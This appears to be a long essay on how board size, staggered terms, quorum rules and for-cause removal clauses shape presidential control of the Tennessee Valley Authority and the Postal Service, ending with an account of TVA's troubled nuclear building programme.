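A better test case would involve a wholly owned corporation whose directors the president appoints and whose charter plainly limits the grounds for removing them. The corporation would have no power to take property, make binding rules, judge disputes or bring enforcement suits. The president would also have to dismiss a director openly over policy, because a court that found good cause would not need to decide whether the clause was valid. The Postal Service's governors can be removed only for cause, but the service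 also has a legal monopoly on letters and employs inspectors who investigate crimes. A new corporation with narrower powers, perhaps one chartered to build AI, could raise the question with fewer complications. Its directors would probably lose, since they would have to persuade the justices that the corporation's work was less executive than the Postal Service's.

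## Whether the size and terms of a board protect it

Even if a charter cannot stop a president from dismissing directors, it can make control of the board slow or difficult to obtain. Congress can add seats, stagger the terms, or require a quorum. It changed all three at TVA in December 2004, although the reformers were mostly concerned with management.

### From three directors to nine

Until then, three full-time directors set TVA's policy and ran its daily operations. Bill Frist, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had wanted to change this since 1997, when TVA raised its electricity rates for the first time in a decade. Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *New management structure coming to TVA* quotes his aim of bringing TVA "in line with other corporations of similar size and scope" and increasing accountability. The agency had 12,000 employees, and directors who run a business that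 large are poorly placed to judge their own management. The TVA inspector general's 2006 *Semiannual Report* mentions a growing sentiment that the old structure was outdated.

The plan was in an energy bill in 2003, according to AP's *Tennessee Senators Call for Change on TVA Board* (2003), but that bill failed. Frist, by then majority leader, got the plan passed a year later as part of a $388 billion spending bill, according to Alabama Public Radio's *TVA Sees Changes in Board* (2004).

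Congress rewrote the TVA's charter to provide for nine part-time directors on five-year terms. At least seven must live in the TVA's service area, and none may be a TVA employee. The directors elect their own chairman, whom the president used to name. They also appoint a chief executive, who serves at their pleasure and can't have sat on the board in the previous two years. Five members make a quorum. A director whose term has ended may stay until a successor takes office or that session of Congress ends, whichever comes first.

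Part-time directors depend heavily on the chief executive for information about the business, and the TVA's would still be political appointees. The qualifications were also loose, since a director needs management experience in a large company, public body or university, but it need not involve electricity. Craven Crowell, a former TVA chairman, later said that Congress should have described the qualifications better. Senator Bob Corker of Tennessee thought the board did not compare with those of the big private utilities in the South, according to *Corker urges change for TVA board* in the Chattanooga Times Free Press.

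The new board also started late. It was due in May 2005, but President George W. Bush had not yet announced his nominees that April, and the members did not take their oaths until 31 March 2006.

### How many seats a president fills

If every director serves a full term and the president and Senate fill each seat as soon as its term ends, the average number of seats a president fills in four years is the number of seats on the board times four, divided by the length of a term in years.

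| Board | Seats | Term | Average filled in four years | Needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA before the reform | 3 | 9 years | 1.3 | 2 |
| TVA since the reform | 9 | 5 years | 7.2 | 5 |
| Postal Service governors | 9 | 7 years | 5.1 | 5 |

The share of a board that a president can fill in four years is four divided by the length of the term in years: 44 percent for the old TVA board, 80 percent for the new one and 57 percent for the Postal Service's governors. The number of seats makes no difference. TVA's reformers tripled the size of the board, but by shortening the terms they gave every president a majority within four years. If the nine directors had served nine-year terms, with one ending each year, a president would have filled four seats in that time, one short of a majority.

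Under the TVA's old charter, a president could replace two of the three directors in only one of every three presidential terms, and not until the last year of that term. Under Congress's transition rules, one to three directors' terms end each May, and six to eight end during a four-year presidency.

A larger board does help against accidents. One unexpected resignation and one expired term are enough to change the majority on a board of three, while a board of nine takes several vacancies, though these can pile up when the Senate is slow to confirm successors. In January 2017 three TVA directors had to leave and two more terms were due to end that May, so the incoming president could name a majority without dismissing anyone. *Trump's picks for TVA board could reshape federal agency*, in the Chattanooga Times Free Press, pointed out that he could do so within four months of taking office.

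### The board loses its quorum

At the start of 2025 TVA had six directors and three empty seats, so it could lose only one more director and still act. Jeff Lyash, the chief executive, announced in January that he would retire. In March Tennessee's two senators, Marsha Blackburn and Bill Hagerty, published an article accusing TVA of moving too slowly on small modular reactors, a new, more compact type of nuclear plant. Camacho (2025), in *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions*, reports that they asked Donald Trump to end the "paralysis" by appointing an interim chief executive.

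The charter gave Trump no such power, and the bylaws let the outgoing chief executive designate a temporary replacement. Trump could still dismiss directors, and his removal of Michelle Moore in late March left exactly five. The board then promoted Don Moul, the chief operating officer, to succeed Lyash, and within days Trump removed Joe Ritch. The timing suggests that the choice of Moul contributed to Ritch's removal. Beth Geer's removal in June left three directors.

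Removing Ritch left four directors, who could not vote in a new chief executive. If the aim was to replace Moul, the removal probably made his job more secure instead.

The *Bylaws of the Tennessee Valley Authority* allow directors without a quorum to do what is needed to keep operations going "along the lines established" while they had one. They may not take TVA into new areas of activity, start new programmes or change its existing direction. The chief executive keeps any powers the board has delegated to him, as well as the authority to carry out approved projects.

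The board had already let Lyash make decisions on new power plants, according to ABC News' *US utility pledges more transparency after lack of notice*. Moore defended the practice for some projects, saying that they last through several boards. Delegation also lets a manager keep making large decisions when there is no working board to supervise him.

At the October 2025 *Hearing on the Nominations of Mitch Graves, Jeff Hagood, Randall Jones*, Shelley Moore Capito, chairman of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, listed three other decisions that had to wait: planning new generating capacity, approving very large customers, and adopting the Integrated Resource Plan, which sets out what kinds of power station TVA might build over the coming decades. She said demand could require 30 to 80 percent more capacity within ten years. Simon Mahan, who heads a renewable-energy association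 in the South, had warned in BPR's *TVA board lacks quorum after Trump fires 2 board members* that the dismissals might slow TVA down, although the senators wanted to speed it up.

TVA's direction shifted somewhat in the meantime. It had planned to close its last coal plants by 2035. In May 2025, after Trump had signed executive orders to help the coal industry, Moul told investors that TVA would reconsider how long the plants should run, according to The Independent's *US's largest public utility says it now doesn't want to close two*. Moul could not cancel the closures without the board, but he could prepare the case for doing so, and he remained attentive to the president even with no board to answer to.

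### Four new directors

Trump took three months to nominate anyone. He named Mitch Graves, Jeff Hagood and Randy Jones on 1 July and Art Graham two weeks later. The Senate confirmed all four on 18 December, and the American Public Power Association reported on 12 January 2026 that they had taken office. TVA had been without a quorum for more than nine months.

At the October hearing, Hagerty praised Trump's "decisive action" and said the old board had put process ahead of progress. Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that Trump had dismissed three Democrats and broken with the convention of a bipartisan board. In his prepared text, *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Whitehouse*, he also called the nominees "a slate of cronies" and asked where their experience in energy was. That was unfair to most of them. Graves and Jones had sat on the boards of city utilities,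 and Graham had regulated Florida's utilities for fifteen years. Whitehouse had better grounds for doubting their independence from the White House, since Graham told the committee he would be a valuable member of "the President's team".

The dismissals gave Trump control of the TVA board perhaps only several months early. Three seats were vacant before he removed anyone, and another term ended in May 2025, so he could have filled four of the nine seats that year by ordinary means. After the dismissals, his appointees had four of seven votes. Without the dismissals, he would have had to wait for three more terms to end in May 2026 and for the Senate to confirm at least one successor to gain a majority. TVA went without a working board for most of a year.

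The new board met in February 2026 and voted to keep the Kingston and Cumberland coal plants in Tennessee open, reversing a commitment to start closing them in 2027. WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026) reports that the board also removed references to renewable energy and diversity policies from its plans, and agreed to supply 150 megawatts to a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. TVA's spokesman said TVA would keep its existing renewable sources but curb growth. Trey Bussey of the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that the old coal plants were themselves unreliable, and Cumberland had indeed failed in extreme cold.

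Newsmax's *Majority Trump-Appointee Board Means TVA in Good Hands* (2026) welcomed the votes and said the new board could "officially make this Trump's TVA". But the vote on renewables was unanimous, so the three directors Joe Biden had appointed supported it too. Demand was rising and management had been rethinking coal since the previous spring, so the old board might have made some of the same decisions. But the three had also seen the president dismiss half of their colleagues, and had reason to fear losing their own seats.

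In August the board adopted the long-delayed resource plan. The missing quorum explains only part of the delay, since the new board itself took seven months. The plan projects a need for 11 to 32 gigawatts of extra capacity by 2040 (TVA, 2026). The board also approved a budget and a separate rate for data centres, meant to keep households from paying for the centres' growing demand. *Years in the making, TVA's long-term energy plan misses the mark* (Barnes, 2026), written for the environmental group Appalachian Voices, argues that politics and industry influenced the plan more than household customers did.

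Under the new majority, Moul announced in April that he would retire on 1 July, little more than a year after his appointment. Mike Skaggs, a retired TVA executive, took over temporarily, and the board made him permanent chief executive in November. Graves, by then the chairman, praised Moul's performance, and there is no public evidence that the board forced Moul out. Trump had sent the board a memorandum directing it to cap top salaries at $500,000, though the charter lets the directors set pay. Rutherford Source's *TVA CEO Don Moul Announces Plans To Retire* puts Moul's package at $1.2 million a year.

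### Who needs the board to act

A quorum rule restrains a president when he needs the board's votes and can't quickly replace the people he dismisses. The Federal Communications Commission was in that position in November 2026. It had two Republican members and one Democrat, Anna Gomez, and it needs three members to act, so the Republicans could not have decided anything if Trump had dismissed her. Yildirim reports in *Republicans Race to Give Trump More Power Over the FCC* that Senator Ron Wyden therefore warned Gomez of speculation that Trump would wait until the Senate had confirmed another Republican. The quorum rule might protect her, but only until that confirmation.

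TVA's quorum rule gave its directors much less protection. The power stations kept running and customers kept paying their bills, so a president could leave the board short of a quorum for months without causing an obvious crisis. The delay mainly affected companies waiting for large power connections and anyone who would need the plants TVA had not yet approved. Trump dismissed the directors even though his allies were among those who wanted quick decisions on reactors. Losing a quorum would harm a corporation that had not yet built anything sooner, because it would have far less business to continue.

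Congress could have avoided the stoppage by basing the quorum on the number of directors in office. Two of the three remaining directors could then have made decisions for a utility that serves ten million people. But under that rule, a president could dismiss every director he disliked and let his allies run the corporation without submitting any nominees to the Senate. With a fixed quorum, he has to go back to the Senate for replacements. The president's party controlled the Senate in 2025, so this requirement only delayed him.

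The TVA board may lose its quorum again even if nobody is dismissed. It had six directors in early December 2026, and the terms of two of them, Graham and Bobby Klein, had expired in May. WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026) reports that both must leave on 3 January, which would reduce the board to four. Trump had renominated Graham and chosen Lee Beaman for Klein's seat, but as of early November the Senate committee had not scheduled a hearing. Trump nominated four other people on 3 December, according to Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026).

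One confirmation before then would keep the quorum. After that, the nominees will face a Senate under Democratic control. The Democrats could refuse to confirm anyone unless Trump restored some of the seats their party lost in 2025. The quorum rule gives them this leverage, which Ritch, Moore and Geer never had. Using it would mean leaving TVA unable to approve new projects while demand for its electricity keeps growing.

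## Whether a board can stand between the president and the manager: the Postal Service

TVA's directors choose its chief executive, but the president can dismiss the directors at will. Congress gave the Postal Service stronger formal protection. Its nine governors choose the postmaster general, only they can dismiss him, and the president may remove a governor only for cause. Several presidents have since tested the arrangement.

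### From patronage to a corporation

For a long time, the Post Office Department was the main source of jobs that a winning party could hand out. The postmaster general sat in the cabinet and had often run the president's campaign, as James Farley had for Franklin Roosevelt in 1932. Members of Congress in effect picked the local postmasters. Congress also set postage rates and wages, so the postmaster general controlled neither the department's prices nor its largest cost.

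In October 1966 a backlog nearly stopped the mail in Chicago. The next year President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission under Frederick Kappel, a former chairman of AT&T, and in 1968 it recommended a self-supporting government corporation without patronage. Congress was slow to act. Then in March 1970 about 200,000 postal workers went on strike illegally over pay, and President Richard Nixon sent troops to New York to move the mail. The settlement made part of a pay rise depend on reorganisation, so the unions had a reason to support it. Nixon signed the Postal Reorganization Act that August.

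The Act took the postmaster general out of the cabinet and ended presidential appointment to the post. Presidents had appointed 59 postmasters general between 1789 and 1969, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Postal Service Board of Governors* (2025). The governors' first choice, in 1971, was Nixon's own postmaster general, Winton Blount. A federal court, in *Order Granting PI* (2026), described the Act as partly an attempt to reduce political influence on the mail. But the statute makes the service "an independent establishment of the executive branch", and both its independence and its place in that branch matter to the governors' legal position.

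### The governors, the regulator and the debt limit

The president appoints the nine governors with the Senate's consent, after consulting the leaders of both parties in Congress. No more than five may belong to one party, and at least four must have shown that they can manage an organisation with 50,000 or more employees. They work part-time for $30,000 a year plus a small fee for meetings. Their terms are staggered, and a governor whose term has ended may stay for up to a year while the Senate considers a successor.

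The postmaster general and a deputy also sit on the board, bringing it to eleven members, six of whom make a quorum. The governors alone set the postmaster general's pay and decide whether to keep him. That takes a majority of the governors in office, so vacancies lower the number of votes needed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the board's bylaws delegate most of its other powers to the postmaster general.

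The 1970 Act also created a separate commission to review postal rates. A 2006 law turned it into the Postal Regulatory Commission and tied the prices of letters and other products with little competition to inflation. The governors have more freedom to set prices for parcels, which customers can send with other carriers. The same law cut the governors' terms from nine years to seven and made the service pay about $5.5 billion a year towards the health care of future retirees. The service stopped making those payments in 2012. In 2022 Congress repealed the requirement, cancelled some $57 billion of missed payments, and made six-day delivery a permanent duty.

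The service has generally received no tax money for its operations since 1982. It may borrow up to $15 billion, a limit that Congress has not raised since 1992.

### Bush threatens the governors

President George H. W. Bush came closest to dismissing governors, in his last weeks in office. The Postal Service was using its own lawyers in a lawsuit over postal rates in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Postal Reorganization Act requires the Justice Department to supply the service's lawyers, and on 11 December 1992 Bush issued a directive to enforce his reading of that rule. When the governors did not comply, he wrote: "I will if necessary exercise my authority to remove Governors."

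Four governors, the postmaster general and his deputy sued President Bush in *MacKie v. Bush*. On 7 January 1993, Judge Oberdorfer (1993) temporarily barred Bush from removing any of them. He reasoned that the appeals court should decide the dispute about lawyers, and might lose its power to do so if Bush first replaced the people who had hired them. He did not decide whether disobeying a presidential directive was cause for removal.

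The term of one plaintiff, Crocker Nevin, had ended in December, and he was serving the extra year that the statute allows. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *MacKie v. Clinton* (1993), the day after the injunction Bush tried instead to fill Nevin's seat with a recess appointment, which does not need the Senate's consent at first. Bush left office twelve days later.

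The governors kept their seats, but the timing helped them. A president with three years left could have appealed or waited for more of their terms to end. The episode is better evidence that a court can keep a board in place during a dispute than that the for-cause clause would ultimately have protected it.

### Twenty months without governors

Protection from dismissal does not help a board whose seats are empty. The Postal Service's board lost its quorum in December 2014 and did not regain it until August 2019, because the Senate let President Barack Obama's nominations lapse and was slow to confirm President Donald Trump's. By 2016 only one governor, James Bilbray, remained. He left that December, and the board had no governors for the next twenty months.

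The board had prepared by delegating its authority to a "temporary emergency committee" of whichever members remained. When no governors were left, the committee consisted of the postmaster general, Megan Brennan, and her deputy, Ronald Stroman, who kept the mail moving. But only governors can dismiss a postmaster general, so for twenty months nobody could have removed Brennan except by impeachment. The 1970 Act was supposed to put a board between the president and the manager. Without the board, the manager had no direct superior, contrary to what the Kappel Commission had recommended.

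### DeJoy under two presidents

In 2020 the governors, all of whom Trump had appointed, chose Louis DeJoy, a logistics executive and Republican donor, as postmaster general. He took over in June and, to cut costs, changed how trucks and sorting plants operated. On-time delivery fell from 92 percent in May to about 81 percent in early August. Trump was attacking mail voting at the time. Several states sued, arguing that slower mail would endanger ballots.

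DeJoy suspended some of the changes that August. In September a federal judge in Washington State went further and granted the states a preliminary injunction (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2020). The states had complained that removing sorting machines would reduce the service's capacity to process ballots quickly. Lee Moak, the governor who led the board's election mail committee, called the charge of a political motive "completely and utterly without merit", according to Linn's Stamp News' *Postal Updates*. Moak was a Democrat, though appointed by Trump, so his denial carries more weight than a Republican's would have. But cutting costs at the wrong time can damage an election even without a political motive. Whatever DeJoy's motive, judges and public pressure restrained him, and the board backed him.

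The same board structure then protected DeJoy from Trump's successor, Joe Biden. Many Democrats wanted DeJoy out when Biden took office in January 2021, but Biden could not dismiss him. By the middle of 2022 Biden had appointed a majority of the governors, but they kept DeJoy. He stayed until March 2025, two months after Biden left office.

This is the best evidence that the design works. The design delayed the new president's majority, and when he had one, his appointees did not simply carry out his party's wishes. Whether the mail benefited is disputed. DeJoy's ten-year plan, Delivering for America, consolidated the delivery network. Lawmakers from both parties and many large mailers have argued that it worsened the service's finances, according to Government Executive's *Postal unions and stakeholders wary as Trump nominates little-known picks*. The board maintains that it improved operations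 and saved money.

### The merger that did not happen

In February 2025, soon after returning to office, Trump suggested "a form of a merger" between the Postal Service and the Commerce Department. The Washington Post reported that he was preparing to dismiss the governors, which the White House denied. Postal workers protested, and neither the merger nor the dismissals followed.

DeJoy left in March, shortly after agreeing to let Elon Musk's cost-cutting team look for savings at the service. In May the governors appointed David Steiner, a former chief executive of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management and a board member of FedEx, a competitor. Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, called him a "handpicked loyalist", according to WBHM's *David Steiner of FedEx is tapped*. Steiner said he believed strongly in the service's independence.

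Biden had appointed four of the five governors at the time. The governors may have chosen Steiner because they thought him the best candidate, or because they wanted someone acceptable to the White House, which was considering whether to dismiss them. If they chose him to satisfy the White House, the president influenced the choice of manager without removing any governors.

### The executive order on mail ballots

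On 31 March 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14399, which tested the Postal Service's independence more directly than any merger plan. It directed the postmaster general to propose a rule on mail ballots. States Newsroom's *Democratic state officials, USPS battle over Trump mail ballot rule* sets out the main terms. A state would have to tell the Postal Service at least 90 days before a federal election whether it planned to send ballots by mail, and provide a list of the people planning to vote that way at least 60 days before. The service would deliver ballots only to people on the states' lists, and the envelopes would need certain barcodes. Separately, the Department of Homeland Security would compile lists of adult citizens and give them to the states.

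The order bypassed the governors and went directly to Steiner, the manager only they can dismiss. Because the board had delegated most of its powers to him, he could apparently act on the order without a vote.

Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued, and the Supreme Court ruled differently on the two strands of the litigation. In June Judge Indira Talwani, in Boston, blocked key parts of the order itself. The Supreme Court voted six to three on 24 August to pause that ruling, because the states had sued before the government had done anything to them. *Supreme Court gives Trump an interim win on his mail voting order* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that the justices took no position on whether the order was legal.

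By then Talwani had issued a second injunction against the Postal Service, this one nationwide, in a related lawsuit on 11 August. The service published its final rule ten days later. The administration asked the Supreme Court to lift this injunction too, but the Court refused on 14 September, saying in a one-paragraph order that the government was unlikely to win. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed only that it was too late to change the rules for the November election, and thought there was "at least a fair prospect" that the rule was within the service's powers. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented.

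Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026) quotes the administration's argument that states can't choose to use the federal mail and then claim exemption from rules on envelopes and addresses. The Postal Service maintained in its final rule that states would still control their voter rolls and decide who votes by mail. Missouri and ten other Republican-led states supported the rule as a safeguard against fraud. But the rule reached well beyond envelopes. If a state left an eligible voter off its list by mistake, that voter's ballot might never arrive.

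The Supreme Court's September decision covered only the 2026 election. The Republican-led states, joined by Texas, have since given notice that they will appeal a separate injunction from a judge in Washington, so the rule could return before the 2028 election.

### Calls to dismiss Steiner

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Steiner on 3 August with five sets of questions about what the service had done to carry out the order. A week later Krishnamoorthi (2026) asked the governors to dismiss Steiner. He said Steiner had ignored several requests for information, had declined to appear before the House oversight committee, and had confirmed to a Senate committee in June that the service would withhold ballots from states that refused to supply voter data.

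The letter gives one side's account and contains some mistakes. Krishnamoorthi addressed it to two governors who had already left, and he described the order as making delivery depend on a federal list, whereas press accounts describe lists that would come from the states. He also wrote before the service published its final rule. In that rule, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did the Supreme Court Rule on Trump's Mail Voting Order?*, which draws on New York Times reporting, the service promised not to apply it in 2026 unless the Supreme Court ruled for the administration. That suggests Steiner was more careful about the courts than the letter implies. Steiner insists that he is not political, according to PBS News' *Postal Service leader tested by Trump's mail voting crackdown* (2026).

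Still, the governors Krishnamoorthi had written to could have dismissed Steiner. Biden had appointed all four then in office, and three votes would have been enough, but they kept him. At their public meeting on 10 November they did not discuss the ballot rule, although postal unions and Democratic election officials were demanding that the service withdraw it. In court the board and Steiner were defendants alongside the president, whereas in 1993 a majority of the board had sued a president over a disagreement about lawyers.

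The governors may have judged that Steiner had a legal duty to follow the order until a court stopped him. They may also have feared for their own seats after the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June. The board had only the six members it needed for a quorum (four governors, Steiner and the deputy), so it would have lost its quorum if the governors had dismissed him without an immediate replacement.

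### Five vacancies and four Republicans

The four governors are Amber McReynolds, an independent who chairs the board; Derek Kan, a Republican; and two Democrats, Daniel Tangherlini and Ronald Stroman. Stroman was once Brennan's deputy. McReynolds's term ends on 8 December 2026, but she may stay another year if the Senate has not confirmed a successor.

In early 2026 Trump nominated four people for the five empty seats: Anthony Lomangino, a waste-management executive and Trump donor; Jeffrey Brodsky, who restructures troubled companies; William Gallo, a retired commodities broker; and Robert Steffens, a former executive at Marvel Entertainment. All four are Republicans. The letter carriers' union pointed out that the Senate has traditionally confirmed governors in bipartisan pairs. Democrats complained that Trump had not consulted their leaders, which the law requires. At a crowded hearing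 in June, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, called the vetting of nominees "unnecessarily rushed", according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026).

The text of the party limit supports Trump's defenders. With Kan, the four nominees would bring the Republicans to five, the legal maximum, and the statute does not require a president to fill seats in any particular order. The White House replied to the Democrats in July by pointing to members of their party whom Trump had nominated for other posts. Some of the service's customers mainly want the vacancies filled. Kathleen Siviter, who represents non-profit mailers, told Government Executive that a full board was imperative after the years when it had shrunk to one governor. She also wondered whether the nominees had the experience the law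 requires.

If the Senate confirms all four, Republicans will hold five of eight seats and can choose the next postmaster general without votes from other members. The party limit would then have prevented a sixth Republican, but it would not have ensured that the majority included anyone from outside the president's party.

Brodsky and Gallo cleared the committee in July, and Steffens had his hearing on 19 November. Kroesen (2026) reported that day, in *USPS Board Nominations Face Scrutiny as Senate Weighs Lame-Duck Confirmations*, that the Senate was still considering their nominations. The Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Trump has a strong reason to hurry.

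### A business that cannot pay its own way

The 1970 reformers expected that a service funded by postage would have less need to please politicians. The Postal Service no longer has that advantage. In the year to September 2026 it lost $6.5 billion on revenue of $82.9 billion. The loss was smaller than the previous year's $9 billion, but Quad's *Postal, Paper & Logistics update* (2026) shows that volumes fell in every category of mail, so the extra revenue came from higher prices. The service also put off about $2.6 billion in pension contributions to save cash, and still owes the money.

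In *Remarks by Postmaster General David Steiner* (2026), Steiner gave Congress two choices. It could let the Postal Service close unprofitable post offices, deliver less often and charge more for letters, or pay for the duties it imposes. He noted that the original law had authorised a "public service reimbursement" to cover those duties. He also asked for more borrowing authority and different pension rules. By November the service was seeking about $2 billion in federal support, and Steiner was warning of closures and slower delivery if Congress did not help.

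He has a fair case, since no private company would choose to serve every rural address at a uniform price. But a manager who needs Congress to pass a law and the president to sign it cannot easily refuse either of them a favour. The governors' protection from removal does not reduce this dependence.

### The governors after *Slaughter*

No court has yet applied *Trump v. Slaughter* to the Postal Service. To keep their protection from removal, the governors would have to show that the service has no executive power. Their main obstacle is *Myers v. United States*, which the Court called the "best word on the subject", according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). Frank Myers was a postmaster who ran one post office in Portland. If a president must be free to dismiss him, it is hard to see why a president may not also dismiss the governors, who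 direct the whole service.

The governors could answer that Congress changed the job in 1970. Myers was a presidential appointee in a cabinet department. Today's postmasters work for a business funded by its sales, and the governors are part-time directors. *Slaughter* leaves some room for this argument, as it does for any corporation that mainly sells a service.

But the service's other functions are a serious problem for the governors, and the ballot rule has made it worse. Government lawyers defended the rule by citing the service's power, "conferred by Congress", to regulate what goes in the mail. A body that can order states to hand over voter lists or lose the use of the mail looks much like the regulators in *Slaughter*. After that defence, the service's lawyers can hardly deny in another case that it has this power.

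History doesn't support the for-cause clause either. The independence of the early national banks helped the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection, but the Post Office had no such independence, and presidents chose its head for 180 years. The 1970 Act also places the service in the executive branch. Courts would therefore probably strike down the clause if a president challenged it.

If the governors' protection against removal without cause survived, which seems unlikely, courts could enforce it as they did for Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. They would then judge a complaint like Bush's in 1992, that the governors had disobeyed him, by whether the governors had broken the law or only displeased him.

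Striking out the clause would not by itself let the president appoint the postmaster general. A court would probably remove the governors' protection but leave in place their power over the postmaster general. That power may even become easier to defend under the Constitution, which lets the heads of a department appoint lesser officers, because the postmaster general is more clearly a lesser officer if the governors answer to the president. A president who wanted a new postmaster general would still have to replace governors or frighten them, as Trump tried to do with TVA's board in 2020.

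A president could replace the head of the Postal Service more easily than the head of the TVA by dismissing board members. The TVA needs five directors to appoint a chief executive, so dismissals can leave too few to replace the incumbent. The Postal Service's governors need only a majority of those in office to appoint a postmaster general. If four were in office, a president could dismiss three, and the remaining governor would arguably be a majority.

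## Who checks a corporation that sets its own prices: TVA's reactors

The Postal Service has to ask Congress for help because its customers no longer cover its costs. TVA's power business has not needed an appropriation since 1959, partly because most of its customers cannot buy electricity from anyone else. TVA's board decides what to charge them, what to build and how much to borrow, up to a ceiling. From 1966 to 1994 TVA spent over $25 billion on nuclear power. It had planned seventeen reactors, of which three were running in 1994.

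### The bargain of 1959

In the 1950s TVA needed more power than its dams could supply, and it had to ask Congress for money each time it needed a coal-fired power station. *Public Law 86-137* (1959) let it sell up to $750 million of bonds for power stations and transmission lines instead. TVA has to repay the bonds solely from its power revenue, and the United States does not guarantee them.

The Treasury has only a small part of the control over TVA's bonds that it has over those of other government corporations. TVA must give the Treasury secretary fifteen days' notice of a sale, and he can object to the timing or the interest rate. If he does, TVA can borrow up to $150 million from the Treasury, and after eight months it can sell enough bonds to repay that loan without his approval.

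The law also governs how the board sets prices. Rates must cover operating costs, payments to states and counties in place of taxes, interest and repayments on debt, and "such additional margin as the Board may consider desirable" for investment. The board must also keep rates as low as is feasible, and no one outside TVA decides whether it has balanced these requirements correctly.

In return, TVA had to repay $1 billion of earlier appropriations over several decades and pay the Treasury a yearly return on the outstanding balance. It also had to stay within the area it served in July 1957, with small exceptions. This boundary, known as "the fence", protected private utilities from a competitor that paid no federal income tax. According to TVA's own history, the deal turned it from "a perennial political football" into a permanent fixture of American life.

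### The checks that remained

An investor-owned utility usually needs a state commission's approval for its retail rates, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviews its wholesale rates. If a state commission decides that a utility built a power station unwisely, it can bar the utility from charging customers for the station, and the shareholders take the loss. TVA has no shareholders, and neither state commissions nor the federal commission can review its rates or its choice of power stations.

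TVA could not run a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which judges whether reactors are safe, not whether anyone needs the electricity. Courts could make TVA obey other laws, and in 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam to protect a small fish. But courts have generally declined to review TVA's rates.

That left Congress's debt ceiling as the main financial check. Congress raised it four times. A 1966 law set it at $1.75 billion, and it rose to $5 billion four years later. Congress then tripled it in 1975 and doubled it in 1979, which brought it to $30 billion. Each request gave legislators a chance to ask what TVA was building, but the most interested ones were not neutral. The U.S. Senate's hearing on the first increase lists nine sponsors of the bill, eight of whom represented states that TVA served.

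The last increase removed even this check for many years. GAO's *Financial Problems Raise Questions About Long-Term Viability* (1995) found that the extra $15 billion was far more than TVA then expected to need for its reactors. TVA could therefore pay for fifteen years of delays and repairs without going back to Congress.

Bond investors had little reason to scrutinize TVA because they believed, as with Fannie Mae, that the government would pay if TVA could not. The rating agencies gave TVA's bonds their highest rating because of its federal status, and Moody's said in 1995 that TVA would be highly unlikely to keep that rating without that status.

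### Seventeen reactors

In the 1960s demand for TVA's electricity was growing by about 8 percent a year, fast enough to double in nine years. At that rate, a system that needed 20 gigawatts of capacity would need 43 gigawatts ten years later. If growth slowed to 2.4 percent, the rate TVA was forecasting by 1995, it would need only about 25. The difference of about 18 gigawatts is nearly as large as the capacity of the whole nuclear programme.

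GAO's 1995 report says TVA announced all seventeen reactors in 1966, but *TVA Prepares to Write Final Nuclear Chapters*, a history by the American Nuclear Society, says TVA was still placing orders in 1972 and 1974, which seems more likely. The seventeen reactors would have produced more than 21 gigawatts. In 1976 TVA said 45 percent of its capacity would be nuclear by 1985.

TVA had begun building nine reactors by the end of 1974, the year the first one entered commercial service. Like the British electricity boards, it committed itself to a series of reactors with little operating experience to learn from. The 1973 energy crisis had by then begun to slow demand, but TVA started building eight more reactors between 1976 and 1978.

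In 1978 GAO criticised TVA for relying almost entirely on a single fifteen-year forecast based on inaccurate and incomplete data. GAO thought the plants already under way, with conservation and better management of demand, could supply the region until 2000. In *Tennessee Valley Authority Can Improve Estimates And Should Reassess Reserve Requirements*, GAO also found that TVA had understated the cost of three plants by several hundred million dollars each, because it had left out some costs and assumed construction schedules it probably could not meet.

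TVA postponed four reactors in May 1979. In December 1980, GAO told Congress that TVA's demand forecasts had kept falling. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the forecasts, the opening speaker suggested that the construction programme might have reached "the point of no return". TVA was still able to cancel eight of the reactors, in 1982 and 1984, but by then it had spent almost $5 billion on them, which it recovered from customers over ten years.

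TVA's board decided on the cancellations itself, after adopting better forecasting methods. GAO could embarrass the board and members of Congress could question it, but nobody outside TVA ordered the cancellations. By 1982 GAO was satisfied with the board's methods, and in *TVA is justified in deferring the Yellow Creek Unit 1 nuclear powerplant* it accepted both the new forecast and the decision to delay.

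| Plant | Reactors planned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, Alabama | 3 | All running, after shutdowns of six to 22 years |
| Sequoyah, Tennessee | 2 | Both running, after shutdowns of three to four years |
| Watts Bar, Tennessee | 2 | Running since 1996 and 2016 |
| Bellefonte, Alabama | 2 | Never finished |
| Hartsville, Tennessee | 4 | Cancelled in 1982 and 1984 |
| Phipps Bend, Tennessee | 2 | Cancelled in 1982 |
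| Yellow Creek, Mississippi | 2 | Cancelled in 1984 |

The seven that run today have a combined capacity of a little over 8 gigawatts, about two-fifths of the original plan.

### The fire and the shutdown

The reactors that TVA did finish also ran badly. In March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam seal and then the cables, some of which served the reactors' safety systems. The fire put two reactors out of service for over a year. The NRC responded with extensive new rules for every American plant, and added more after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The rules made unfinished reactors more expensive for all utilities, and TVA had more unfinished reactors than any other utility.

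Between 1980 and 1984, the third reactor at Browns Ferry received the NRC's lowest ratings for quality assurance and operations. In 1985, after repeated safety concerns, TVA shut down all five of its licensed reactors. It produced no nuclear electricity in 1986 or 1987.

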